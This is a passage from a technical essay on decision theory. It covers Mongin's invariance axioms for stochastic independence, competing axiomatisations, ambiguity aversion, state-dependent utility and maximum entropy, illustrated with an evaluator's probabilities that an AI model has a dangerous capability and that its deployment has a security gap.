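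Invariance does the rest. On the C row she ranks pairs of payments by f + g, and on the other row by h + k. If the rankings agree for all pairs, one sum must be an increasing transformation of the other. A result about functional equations then shows that the transformation can only be a change of scale and origin. Ignoring constants, which don't affect preferences, there is a positive number r with f = r × h and g = r × k. Invariance of the columns gives a positive number m with f = m × g and h = m × k. All four functions are therefore multiples of k:

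- "C and G" has weight r × m,
- "C only" has weight r,
- "G only" has weight m,
- "neither" has weight 1.

Dividing these weights by their sum, (1 + r)(1 + m), turns them into probabilities. The probability of C and G is then r/(1 + r) times m/(1 + m), the product of the marginals. For the evaluator, r is 1/4 and m is 1/9, so her weights are 1/36, 1/4, 1/9 and 1, which give the probabilities 0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.72 in the independent table.

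The colleague reaches the second step but not the third, because no single r relates his two rows. His probability for "C and G" is four times his probability for "G only", but his probability for "C only" is less than a sixth of his probability for "neither".

### Separating expected utility from independence

Theorem 1 yields expected utility and independence at once, which Mongin regards as both an attraction and a weakness. The weakness is that the theorem has no axiom for independence that an agent could reject while still maximising expected utility. If we drop invariance altogether, we lose both independence and the separation of probability from utility. This puts the colleague in the same class as agents whose preferences have no expected utility form.

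Theorem 2 solves this by adding a third dimension to the consequences, most naturally time. Suppose the corn producer's proceeds, or the developer's, arrive over several years. An act now specifies a payment for each year i in each cell (s, t). The agent again has a continuous order over all acts and prefers more money to less in any year and any cell.

The first part of the theorem is about expected utility alone. It requires the agent's conditional preferences given each year, and given each cell, to be complete and transitive. It also requires her to rank streams of payments in the same way in every cell. She does all this if and only if she ranks acts by

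W(x) = the sum, over all s, t and i, of π(s, t) × u_i(x_i(s, t)),

where π is a joint probability, positive for every cell, and u_i is the utility of money in year i. There is only one such π, and it need not be a product. The evaluator and her colleague can both satisfy this part, with the independent table as π for her and the dependent table for him. (The conditions on cells appear in the version that Mongin presented at a conference in 2017. The accepted manuscript of the journal article omits them, but the theorem fails without them.)

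The second part adds the condition that the agent's row preferences are complete, transitive and invariant. This condition and the earlier ones all hold if and only if π(s, t) = p(s) × q(t). The evaluator and her colleague disagree about the added condition, which he can reject while keeping expected utility.

Including time lets invariance serve two separate purposes. When an agent ranks streams the same way in every cell, one utility scale serves for all the cells, and any remaining difference in how much a cell counts must be a difference in its probability. Invariance across rows can then determine how those probabilities are related. This interpretation assumes that the passing of time doesn't interact with the uncertainty. For example, if the developer might close the gap after the first year, "G" would not mean the same thing in each year, and the evaluator would have to describe the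 states more finely. The third dimension could instead be the place where payments arrive, or another source of uncertainty.

### Invariance on one side

The second part of Theorem 2 requires only the rows to be invariant, and invariance of the columns follows. Once the agent has a joint probability, invariant rows mean that the probability of a gap is the same given C as given no C, which implies the product rule. The probability of C is therefore also the same whether or not there is a gap. For the evaluator, the probability of C given a gap is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20, which equals the overall probability of C.

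Branden Fitelson and Alan Hájek have complained about this symmetry, which means that ordinary probability theory cannot express the idea that A is independent of B while B depends on A. Mongin thinks the complaint is fair for causal or logical independence, but is less sure that it is fair for informational independence. His framework does let one state the two invariance conditions separately, and they are distinct until all the axioms for expected utility are in place.

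Suppose an agent has a single source of income whose value to her depends on whether there is a gap. If there is no gap, x units of money have utility x. If there is a gap, additional money quickly loses its value, and x units have utility 1 − e^(−x). She adds these utilities within each row and weights the rows 0.20 for C and 0.80 for no C. Her row preferences are invariant because she evaluates both rows by the same sum. She can choose between a bet that pays 10 if C and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of 1. Given no gap, she values the bet at 2 and the sure payment at 1, so she takes the bet. Given a gap, she values the bet at 0.20 and the sure payment at about 0.63, so she takes the sure payment, which means her column preferences are not invariant.

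This agent has the form that Mongin and Pivato derive when rows and columns both have well-ordered preferences but only one family is invariant. The form assigns probabilities to C and no C but none to G, since any weight on the gap could equally be part of the utility of money when there is a gap. The weight on C is the same in both columns, but her attitude to risk differs between them, so even here the failure of invariance on one side does not show that G is informative about C. Mongin concedes that his framework may be the wrong one for studying independence that runs in only one direction, and that it is unclear what framework would be better.

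Mongin points out that someone who finds the axioms for expected utility compelling can take the result as a justification of the symmetry. The result can also count as evidence against the axioms for someone who finds the symmetry arbitrary.

### More sources, and possibilities with probability zero

The third dimension in Theorem 2 can itself be a source of uncertainty. If the agent's preferences are also invariant across that source's possibilities, the joint probability is a product of three marginals, and a single utility function replaces the separate functions u_i. Suppose the evaluator also considers whether anyone will try to misuse the model, and gives an attempt a probability of 0.50. Under these conditions, her probability for the capability, the gap and the attempt together is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01. The same method works for any finite number of sources.

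With three sources, checking independence pair by pair isn't enough. For example, the sources could be the results of two fair coin tosses and whether those results match. Any two of these are independent, but the probability that both coins land heads and fail to match is 0, while multiplication gives 1/8. Invariance rules out this case because it applies to the agent's preferences over bets on two sources jointly, with the third held fixed. Given a match, she would rather bet that the coins show the same face than different faces, and given no match, her preference reverses.

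Theorem 1 also excludes probabilities of zero, since an agent who prefers more money in every cell cannot regard any cell as impossible. It therefore does not cover an evaluator who is certain that the model lacks full capability and is unsure only whether it has partial capability or none. The evaluator could delete the row for full capability before applying the theorem, but Mongin prefers a theorem that allows zero probabilities, partly because players in game theory may disagree about which possibilities have probability zero.

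Mongin calls a row or column null if the agent is indifferent between all payments there. Theorem 4, the extended version, requires the preference for more money only in cells whose row and column are both non-null, and it requires at least two non-null rows and two non-null columns. Preferences must still be complete and transitive in every row and column, but invariance applies only to the non-null ones, because an agent who is indifferent between all payments in one row can't rank them as she does elsewhere. He also adds a technical condition on preferences in cells that lie in both a null row and a null column. The result is the same product formula, with probability zero for exactly the null rows and columns.

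Theorem 4 does not cover the preferences of an evaluator who is certain that full capability and a gap never occur together but gives each some chance separately. Her joint probability for the two would be zero, but the product of their separate probabilities would not, since both are positive.

### Comparison with Savage's postulates

Both theories include P1, the requirement of a single order. Given P1, the sure-thing principle P2 amounts to requiring complete and transitive conditional preferences on every event. Mongin requires them only on certain events. The four cells of the running example form 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. Mongin's conditions cover eight of these: the two rows, the two columns, and the four single cells, where the agent prefers more money. Gorman's theorem implies that conditional preferences on the other six are also complete and transitive.

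Mongin describes his conditions on rows and columns as a dominance principle that is weaker than P2 and more widely accepted. That is true of each condition separately, but together they require the full additive form. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1948 result by André Nataf and argues that its consequences have gone largely unnoticed. Many theories of choice relax P2 to allow for caution or pessimism while keeping some form of dominance. With two dimensions, they cannot do this and keep dominance for both rows and columns.

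Their example is a manager who receives payments today and next year, and who thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. She adds up the payments for each kind of weather and, out of caution, gives extra weight to the worse total. She can choose to receive an extra 1 today either if it rains or if it is sunny. When next year's payment is 2 if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, she takes the extra 1 for rain, since totals of 1 and 2 seem safer to her than 0 and 3. If next year's payments are reversed, she takes the extra 1 for sunshine. Her preference about today's payments thus depends on next year's, although she only meant to be cautious about the weather. An evaluator who wants to give the worst cases more weight than expected utility allows would face the same difficulty with capability and gaps, and could not keep well-ordered preferences on both the rows and the columns.

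Invariance is closest to P3. P3 covers more events, but it applies only to acts that pay a constant amount on the event, and the gap bet's payment varies within a row. Invariance also covers acts like the gap bet, so it can exclude the colleague's reversal, which P3 permits.

Mongin's conditions include no counterpart to P4, the condition that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. His "best guess" is that he doesn't need it because consequences are amounts of money and the agent always prefers more. P4 follows from the probability and utility that the theorem produces.

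Savage also needed infinitely many states, so the earlier comparison between the evaluator and her colleague required a spinner. Mongin's theorem needs only the four cells because it lets the payments vary continuously instead, as with the prize z. The point at which an agent switches from the no-gap bet to the gap bet shows the odds she assigns to a gap.

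## Other axioms that yield independence

Mongin names three earlier papers that anticipate his invariance condition, and several later papers derive a product probability in other ways. The axiom systems differ mainly in how much they assume about probability.

### Invariance with given lotteries

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, used Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 framework, in which an act yields a lottery in each state, with chances known in advance. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, explain the idea with Anscombe and Aumann's own metaphor of a horse race and a roulette wheel. Everyone knows the wheel's frequencies, so it can be used to measure an evaluator's probabilities for the race, which has no known frequencies. If the evaluator regards a prize that depends on C as exactly as good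 as a 20% chance of the same prize on the wheel, her probability for C is 0.20.

In the running example, each cell of the table would hold a ticket instead of a sum of money. Blume and his co-authors require the agent to rank pairs of tickets the same way on every row. This invariance condition is Mongin's, with tickets in place of money. Their main subject was lexicographic probability, where an agent has a first probability and consults further ones only to break ties. An agent with a single ordinary probability is a special case. They suggested that invariance makes this agent's joint probability a product but did not prove it. Mongin proves it by adapting the proof of his second theorem. He notes that it should be enough to require invariance for all the sources except one, because the other axioms of the framework already give expected utility.

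Battigalli and Veronesi (1996), in *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events*, extended this work to agents whose conditional probabilities are basic, not calculated from unconditional ones. If the evaluator gives C a probability of zero, the product rule holds whatever she thinks about the gap. But if her conditional probabilities are basic, the probability of a gap given C still has a definite value, and independence can require it to equal the overall probability of a gap.

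### A condition on two events

*The Foundations of Decision Theory* (Bernardo, Ferrándiz and Smith, 1985) assumes from the start that some events have probabilities and uses them to measure the probabilities of other events. It states a preference condition for two events E and F, which need not come from separate sources, and derives both expected utility and P(E and F) = P(E) × P(F). Mongin finds this condition close in spirit to the informational reading of independence, though different from his own condition.

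The spinner can illustrate a condition of this type. The evaluator finds the arc that she considers exactly as good to bet on as G, and its length is 0.10. She then repeats the comparison with both bets called off unless C is true. If the matching arc still has length 0.10, she treats C and G as independent. Her colleague's matching arc grows from 0.10 to 0.40, so the colleague does not treat them as independent.

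A condition on two events is weaker than invariance. In the earlier example with three levels of capability, the gap has probability 0.04 given no capability, 0.20 given partial capability and 0.10 given full capability. Full capability and the gap are independent, so they would satisfy a condition on those two events. The example still violates invariance, because the ranking of some pair of bets on the gap would reverse between capability levels. An evaluator who needs only the joint probability of full capability and a gap could rely on the weaker condition.

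### The charge of circularity

Mongin accepts that Anscombe and Aumann's framework is convenient but objects that it begs the question, because a theory meant to explain where an agent's probabilities come from should not assume any at the start. Its defenders usually answer that the chances on the tickets are objective, like the frequencies of a roulette wheel, and so differ in kind from the beliefs they measure. Mongin replies that nothing in the formal system makes the chances objective.

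The framework also assumes some independence. *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes the roulette wheel as a randomising device that is stochastically independent of the main source of uncertainty. A ticket with a 20% chance of winning has that chance whether or not C is true, and the framework cannot describe a wheel that favours red when C is true. This assumption doesn't settle whether C and G are independent of each other, since both belong to the horse race.

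Grabisch and colleagues replace the wheel with a second source of uncertainty that has no given probabilities. Their two key axioms both express a kind of independence between the sources in terms of choices. They derive expected utility with a product probability from these axioms and some background conditions, and describe the result as a purely subjective version of Anscombe and Aumann's theorem.

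Bastianello and Vergopoulos borrow the two-source setting but keep a given probability on one source. Let that source be two spins of a spinner. Their dominance axiom says that if two bets are equally good given each possibility about the model's capability, they are equally good overall. For their independence axiom, suppose the agent regards a bet on C as exactly as good as a bet that the first spin lands in an arc of length 0.20, and let H be the event that the second spin lands in the top half of the circle. The axiom requires her to regard a bet on "C and H" as exactly as good as a bet on "the arc and H", whether or not both bets also pay on some further event that excludes H.

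The probability of "the arc and H" is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so "C and H" gets 0.10 too. Multiplication is given for the two spins, and the axiom extends it to C. Grabisch and colleagues have no such given case to start from. Their approach suits the evaluator better, because neither of her sources has known chances.

*Subjective Probability and Stochastic Independence* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2022) uses independence to derive expected utility. Its new axiom, Subjective Independence, requires consistency between two forms of stochastic independence that an observer can infer from the agent's choices. The paper also presents the axiom as a subjective version of the independence axiom for gambles. That axiom concerns mixtures of gambles, in which a device unrelated to the gambles, such as a coin, determines which one the agent receives. When chances are not given, the agent's choices have to show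 which events can serve as the device.

Both papers answer the objection about given probabilities, but an agent without given probabilities still has to judge whether the sources are related. The colleague with the dependent table maximises expected utility but violates both Mongin's axioms and those of Grabisch and colleagues.

| | Given at the start | Condition on bets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
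| Mongin | Money payments, no probabilities | Bets on one source keep their ranking whatever the other source turns out to be | Expected utility and a product probability |
| Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel | Lotteries with known chances | The same, with lottery tickets as payments | A product probability, once the framework has given expected utility |
| Bernardo, Ferrándiz and Smith | A probability scale for some events | A condition on two particular events | Expected utility, and the product rule for those events |
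| *Subjective Probability and Stochastic Independence* | No probabilities | Two forms of independence, inferred from choices, agree | A step towards expected utility |
| Grabisch and colleagues | Two sources, no probabilities | Two axioms about independence between the sources | Expected utility and a product probability |

### Two probabilities with different caution

An agent may treat two sources as independent and still be more cautious about one of them. Nau (2006), in *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities*, and Ergin and Gul (2009), in *A Theory of Subjective Compound Lotteries*, give axioms for such preferences, known as second-order expected utility. In Ergin and Gul's version, the agent ranks acts by

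V(x) = the sum, over all s, of p(s) × v(the sum, over all t, of q(t) × u(x(s, t))).

She first calculates the expected utility of each row, then applies the function v to each result and averages them. If v flattens as its argument grows, she is more averse to risk from the rows than to risk from the columns. The rows might represent doubt about which account of the columns is right, or uncertainty that she will resolve earlier.

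Suppose the rows are C and no C, utility equals money, and v is the square root. A bet that pays 100 if there is a gap (G) has an expected value of 10 in each row, so she values it the same as a sure 10. A bet that pays 100 if C is true has a value of 0.20 × √100 = 2, the same as a sure 4, since √4 = 2. She therefore prefers to bet on G, although she considers C twice as probable. A bet that pays 100 if both C and G are true is worth only about 0.40 to her, although its expected value would be 2 if she multiplied her two probabilities to get 0.02.

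Ergin and Gul's key axiom, as Monet and Vergopoulos explain it, strengthens a relative of Savage's P4. Under this axiom, if she would rather bet on one capability event than another, that preference must hold even when the prizes are themselves bets on the gap. Ergin and Gul's formula uses the same q in every row, so the two sources are independent even when v is curved. Nau's formula allows the probability of a gap to vary from row to row.

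If v is a straight line, Ergin and Gul's formula becomes expected utility with the product p(s) × q(t). According to Mongin, Ergin and Gul prove that this happens exactly when the agent is indifferent between risky and non-risky second-order prospects with the same mean. He writes that Nau's formula reduces to a product too, but there a straight v only gives expected utility with whatever joint probability the agent has, including that of the dependent table. The joint probability is a product only if the probability of a gap is also the same in every row.

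Mongin's condition that column preferences be complete and transitive forces v to be straight. The agent with the square root violates it. Suppose she must choose between two bets that pay only if there is a gap. The first pays 10 if C, and the second pays 1 if not C. She values the first at 0.20 × √1 = 0.20 and the second at 0.80 × √0.1, or about 0.25, so she takes the second. If both bets also pay 10 when there is neither a capability nor a gap, the first is worth 2.60 and the second about 2.41, so she takes the first. The extra payment is the same in both bets and lies outside the column for G, but it reverses her preference within that column.

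### When beliefs are not a single probability

Suppose an evaluator cannot defend exact figures and will say only that the probability of C lies between 0.10 and 0.30 and that of G between 0.05 and 0.15. There are three common ways to describe such an agent. A maxmin agent evaluates each act by the least favourable probability in her set. An agent with Bewley preferences prefers one act to another only if every probability in her set supports the preference, and otherwise leaves them unranked. A Choquet agent gives events weights that need not add up as probabilities do, for example 0.10 to C and 0.70 to no C. All three can be averse to ambiguity, which means preferring bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones.

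Ambiguity aversion conflicts with full independence in both directions. Monet and Vergopoulos use a fair coin and an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose a bet that pays 10 on heads is worth 5 to an agent, as is the same bet on tails, but a bet that pays 10 on red is worth only 4, as is the same bet on black. Now consider a bet that pays 10 if the result is heads and red or tails and black. Whatever the colour, this is a bet on one side of the coin, so it should be worth 5. Whichever way the coin lands, it is a bet on one colour, so it should be worth 4. The agent can't accept both arguments unless she gives up her aversion to the urn.

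The first argument makes sense if the colour is settled first, and the second if the coin lands first. Participants in experiments often do not value the mixed bet as the first argument implies they should. Monet and Vergopoulos cite a study by Dominiak and Schnedler in which about half of the ambiguity-averse participants were indifferent between the mixed bet and a bet on a colour. In another experiment, only a third of such participants chose the mixed bet, whichever order the experimenters announced.

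Ceron and Vergopoulos (2021) prove a general version of this conflict in *On stochastic independence under ambiguity*. Their axiom compares two acts row by row, using the agent's ordinary preferences over bets on the gap. If she likes each row of one act at least as much as the same row of the other, she must like the whole act at least as much. The same holds for columns. If she already maximises expected utility, either half of the axiom is enough to make her probability a product. For example, consider a bet that pays 1 on "C and G". In the C row it is a bet on the gap, which she values at 0.10, so she can replace it there with a sure 0.10. The whole bet is therefore worth as much to her as a payment of 0.10 if C is true, which is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

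But for a maxmin agent who excludes no cell of the table, the two halves together leave only one probability in her set, the product of her marginals. She can keep her ambiguity if she accepts the full axiom in one direction only. If she accepts it for rows, her set combines each probability of C with a probability of a gap chosen separately for each row. Her range of probabilities for a gap is then the same whether or not C is true, but her range for C depends on whether there is a gap. For example, one member of her set assigns C a probability of 0.30, and a gap a probability of 0.15 if C is true and 0.05 if it is not. Under that member, learning that there is a gap raises the probability of C to about 0.56.

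Choquet preferences leave even less room. Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, finds that uncertainty-averse Choquet preferences reduce to expected utility once the agent treats a randomising device as independent, while maxmin preferences can remain cautious. A fair coin shows why. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5. If C carries no information about the coin, the agent should still pay 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails when C is true, and a sure 0.5 when it is not. Writing w for her weights, the Choquet rule values this bet at

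0.5 × w(not "C and tails") + 0.5 × w(C and heads).

This equals 0.5 only if the two weights add up to 1. The same holds with heads and tails exchanged. Uncertainty aversion, in the sense that Klibanoff uses, requires w(A or B) + w(A and B) to be at least w(A) + w(B) for any two events. Applying this twice gives

- w(C) ≥ w(C and heads) + w(C and tails),
- 1 + w(no C) ≥ w(not "C and tails") + w(not "C and heads") = 2 − w(C and heads) − w(C and tails).

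Adding these gives w(C) + w(no C) of at least 1, and uncertainty aversion prevents the sum from exceeding 1, so weights of 0.10 and 0.70 are impossible. A maxmin agent avoids this result because every probability in her set can treat the coin as fair given C, which makes the bet worth exactly 0.5 under all of them. The result also depends on applying the weights to combinations of C and the coin. Grabisch and colleagues extend their theorem to an agent who averages over one source in the ordinary way and applies Choquet weights only to the other, and this agent can remain cautious.

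For a set of probabilities, one could require C and G to be independent under every member. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* calls this strict independence and notes that it conflicts with the usual assumption that the set contains all mixtures of its members. For example, suppose C and G are independent under two members, with marginals 0.10 and 0.05 under the first and 0.30 and 0.15 under the second. An equal mixture of the two has marginals 0.20 and 0.10, as in the running example, but its joint probability is (0.005 + 0.045)/2 = 0.025, not the 0.02 that independence would require.

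A more flexible definition requires that information about one source leave the set of probabilities for the other unchanged. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) calls this mutual irrelevance and notes that it gives ordinary independence when the set contains a single probability. Ceron and Vergopoulos show that an agent with Bewley preferences satisfies their axiom exactly when her set has this property. For a maxmin agent, this property corresponds to a weaker axiom about comparisons with sure amounts.

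Many different sets can have this property for the same marginals. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed one that contains all products of the permitted marginals and all mixtures of those products. The largest such set also includes probabilities under which the gap has probability 0.05 given C and 0.15 given no C. The lowest probability that C and G are either both true or both false is 0.64 in Gilboa and Schmeidler's set and about 0.628 in the largest one. *Stochastic Independence under Knightian Uncertainty* (Pejsachowicz, 2016) shows that the usual independence axiom therefore does not identify a unique model of independent beliefs under Bewley preferences. The paper introduces the "product equivalent" of an act and uses it to single out one model for both Bewley and maxmin agents.

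The choice between these sets does not affect the release decision. In each set, the probability of C is at most 0.30 and the probability of a gap given C is at most 0.15, so the joint probability lies between 0.005 and 0.045. The expected utility of releasing the model is then between 1 and 9, and both a maxmin agent and an agent with Bewley preferences would prefer releasing it to withholding it.

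## Whether these axioms justify independence or only express it

The evaluator who reports 0.02 may hope that Mongin's theorem entitles her to that figure. She could argue as follows:

1. My preferences should satisfy the axioms of subjective expected utility.
2. They should also satisfy invariance, so I should rank bets on the gap the same way whether or not the model has the capability.
3. So my joint probability for C and G is the product of my marginals, and I may multiply 0.20 by 0.10.

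The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 has critics, and *Expected Utility, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses whether expected utility requires too much of a rational agent. It also discusses a popular defence of the theory against the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, in which many people make choices that seem reasonable but violate the theory. The defence redescribes the consequences until the violation disappears. But the evaluator's colleague also accepts premise 1 and still gets 0.08, so their disagreement is about premise 2.

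### Is invariance a demand on everyone?

Savage meant his ordering axiom to apply to any agent, whatever she believes. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, we can criticise her without asking what she thinks about AI models. We can't criticise the colleague this way, because he violates invariance on the basis of a belief about software, namely that the capability makes a gap more likely. He may be wrong about that. But if he adopted invariance while still believing it, he would have to ignore the capability result when choosing between the gap bet and the no-gap bet, which would leave him 0.28 worse off by his own reckoning.

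If invariance held for every pair of sources of uncertainty, learning would be impossible. A capability test and the capability itself are two such sources. Suppose the test comes out positive with probability 0.90 if the capability is present and 0.10 if it is absent. A positive result should then raise the probability that the capability is present from 0.20 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. An agent whose preferences were invariant across these two sources would leave it at 0.20, so she would have no reason to run the test.

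According to Mongin, Bruno de Finetti had a similar worry in 1931 and objected to treating repeated trials of an experiment as independent, because this would prevent anyone from learning from the results. Mongin replies that an agent can also reasonably believe that one trial teaches her nothing about the next, and that she has to decide which case she is in.

So premise 2 has to be about C and G in particular, and the evaluator needs a reason to accept it. If her only reason is that she thinks neither is informative about the other, she has assumed what she wanted to prove. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise on the same grounds. Mongin calls independence "an optional property of a probability measure" and doesn't offer his theorem as a proof that people ought to multiply.

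The condition is still useful to an evaluator who multiplies out of habit. Suppose she would rather have 1 if there is no gap than 5 if there is one. We can ask whether she would still prefer this after being told that the model has the capability. If she hesitates, she probably doesn't hold the belief that her multiplication requires.

### Payoffs that matter more in some states

Her answer to that question may also reflect something other than her beliefs. Suppose she thinks C and G are independent, but a unit of money is worth eight times as much to her if both are true, perhaps because the developer would then be paying to contain an incident. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. Given C, the gap bet is now worth 0.10 × 5 × 8 = 4.0 to her and the no-gap bet 0.90, so she takes the gap bet. Given no C, the values are 0.50 and 0.90 as before, so she takes the no-gap bet.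 Her choice therefore depends on C even though her probability of a gap does not.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the colleague keeps the dependent table, but creditors will take 25 of every 26 units he receives if C and G are both true. If his utility equals the money he keeps, payoffs in that state are worth 1/26 of their normal value to him.

| | Gap bet, given C | No-gap bet, given C | Gap bet, given no C | No-gap bet, given no C |
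|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent beliefs, weight 8 on "C and G" | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dependent beliefs, weight 1/26 on "C and G" | 0.077 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.975 |

The colleague now prefers the no-gap bet in both rows, and his preference between any other two bets is also the same in both rows. In each row, a unit paid if there is a gap counts for 1/39 as much as a unit paid if there isn't. His column preferences are also invariant. An observer who inferred his probabilities directly from his bets would get about 0.133 for C, 0.025 for G and 0.0033 for both, which is exactly the product of the first two. His actual probability for both is 0.08, which is 24 times as high.

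Mongin discusses the first kind of case. He argues that an agent with invariant preferences would not use news about one source to draw conclusions about the other. He says that only the converse is problematic, because preferences may differ between rows for reasons of taste. But his argument assumes that the agent would rather have the larger payment in the more probable cell. The colleague with the creditors would not, so with state-dependent utility the inference fails in both directions.

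Such agents satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Savage's P3 requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in one cell by eight doesn't change their order. The second of Mongin's theorems, with payments spread over several years, also allows such agents if the factor of eight applies to every year. Each theorem will represent this evaluator as an expected utility maximiser who gives "C and G" a probability of 0.16/1.14, or about 0.14, although she believes it to be 0.02. The theorem's probability is unique only among representations in which utility is the same in every state. That utility is the same in every state is an extra assumption, and the agent's choices among these acts can't show whether it is true.

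Mongin excludes such utilities by assumption. He says that all the ordinary axiomatisations of expected utility do this, admits that it narrows the range of application, and adopts it "for lack of a better solution". This is a considerable limitation in safety work, because "C and G", the state in which serious harm can occur, is also the state in which a developer's money is most likely to have an unusual value.

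Describing consequences more fully, as Savage advised about the bathing suit, would distinguish 5 units received during an incident from 5 units received on an ordinary day. But Mongin's theorem requires the agent to compare acts that put any consequence in any cell, so the evaluator would have to say how much she would like "money received during an incident" in a state where no incident occurs.

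Another approach is to look for an axiom that separates beliefs from tastes. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* identifies one for agents who are averse to uncertainty, whose beliefs may be imprecise and whose tastes may vary with the state. Its examples include climate decisions where the trade-off between goods depends on how the climate turns out. Separating beliefs from tastes would help an observer find out what the evaluator believes about C and G, but it wouldn't give the evaluator a reason to believe it.

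Some state-dependent utilities preserve invariance but still distort the probabilities inferred from bets. In the earlier small-world example, where money is worth twice as much to the evaluator if C is true, her ranking within each row stays the same, but the joint probability inferred from her bets is 0.033. The observer would correctly conclude that she treats the events as independent but would get their joint probability wrong.

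### One-way independence and causes

An evaluator might also try to support premise 2 with a causal argument. A gap in a company's network doesn't make a model more capable, so she concludes that the gap is irrelevant to C. Since independence is symmetric, she infers that C is also irrelevant to the gap and that she may multiply their probabilities.

The mistake is in the first step. Fitelson and Hájek (2014), in *Declarations of independence*, point out that your survival depends causally on a healthy distribution of air molecules around you, but the distribution doesn't depend on your survival. Still, someone who learns that you are alive can infer that the air near you is breathable. In the same way, finding a gap can be evidence that a model is capable without making it capable. In the dependent table, finding a gap raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.80. To support premise 2 with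 causal knowledge, the evaluator would normally have to rule out both a causal influence in either direction and a common cause, such as a rushed release.

Even specialists can confuse the causal and informational readings of independence. Mongin points out that Luce and Narens explain independence as the condition that knowledge of one event "does not affect the other", when they should have written that it does not affect knowledge of the other.

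Fitelson and Hájek also object to the multiplication rule itself. If X has probability zero, then P(X and X) = 0 = P(X) × P(X), so the rule makes X independent of itself. They find this absurd, since nothing could be more relevant to X than X. They also consider a machine that produces coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.9 has probability zero, so the rule makes it independent of the coin's landing heads, even though anyone who accepted the hypothesis would raise their probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9.

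Their remedy is to take conditional probability as basic, as Battigalli and Veronesi did, using a theory of Karl Popper's. They offer two definitions of what it means for A to be independent of B. The first requires that P(A given B) = P(A), and the second that P(A given B) = P(A given not B). Neither definition is symmetric. Suppose we pick a point at random between 0 and 1, and let A be the event that it is exactly 1/2 and B the event that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of A is 0 whether or not B occurs, so A is independent of B. But B has probability 1 given A and 1/2 given not A, so B depends on A.

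Not everyone who starts from Popper's theory accepts this. Miller (2018) points to a definition that Popper proposed in 1994 and that English-language writers have neglected. It requires the conditional probabilities to match in both directions, which restores the symmetry. Fitelson and Hájek also grant that evidential independence appears to be symmetric, though they wonder whether it would still appear so under their revision.

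The dispute doesn't affect the running example, because all these definitions agree when both events have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, as C and G do. It could affect an evaluator who spreads her belief smoothly over a safeguard's possible failure rates, because each exact rate then has probability zero. Under the multiplication rule, "the rate is exactly 0.003" would count as independent of whether the next attempt gets through, so she should use conditional probabilities instead.

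### Independence as the default

Mongin's condition concerns only what the agent takes to be informative, so an evaluator can satisfy it because she has never looked for a link between C and G. She may even offer the fact that she knows of no link as her justification for multiplying until she learns of one.

The principle of maximum entropy puts that reasoning in a precise form. The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced it in 1957 as a way of choosing probabilities from partial information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argues that decision theory lacks satisfactory foundations as long as the choice of prior probabilities is arbitrary, and presents the principle as one step towards a solution. The entropy of a distribution is

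H = −(the sum, over all possibilities, of p × ln p).

Entropy is largest when the probabilities are equal and falls as they become concentrated. Under the maximum entropy principle, you adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what you know.

In the running example the evaluator knows only the marginals, so the joint probability x is still open. The four cells are x, 0.20 − x, 0.10 − x and 0.70 + x. Setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives

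x(0.70 + x) = (0.20 − x)(0.10 − x),

and the solution is x = 0.02. The independent table has an entropy of about 0.825 and the dependent table about 0.729. The difference, 0.097, measures how much information C and G carry about each other in the dependent table. By adopting that table, the argument goes, the evaluator would be claiming information that she doesn't have.

Physicists teach this result with a puzzle about kangaroos. BenZvi's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* uses a version from Gull and Skilling, in which a third of kangaroos are left-handed and a third drink Foster's. Students must estimate what share are left-handed Foster's drinkers. Any share from zero to a third fits the facts, and maximum entropy gives a ninth.

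One argument for the principle relies on counting. If 20 of 100 models have the capability and 10 have a gap in their deployment setting, there are about 14,000 times as many ways for two of the gaps to fall on capable models as for eight to do so. More generally, Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, explains that if all the detailed arrangements that fit the known facts are equally probable, nearly all the probability in a large system lies close to the distribution with the highest entropy. But treating every placement of the gaps as equally probable already assumes that gaps fall on models without regard to capability. Korbel derives the usual entropy formula for systems that arise from independent sampling, and shows that correlations and other constraints can change the count and lead to different formulas.

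The other main argument, from consistency, is due to Shore and Johnson, in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, which appeared in a journal in 1980. They set out conditions that any method of choosing probabilities should meet and argued that only maximising entropy, or its generalisation to arbitrary priors, meets them all. For example, the method should give a single answer, and relabelling the possibilities shouldn't change it. The condition that matters here is system independence. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, distinguish two versions of it:

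- The weak version says that if you have separate information about two separate systems, it shouldn't matter whether you process it system by system or all at once.
- The strong version adds that the resulting joint distribution must be the product of the two separate ones.

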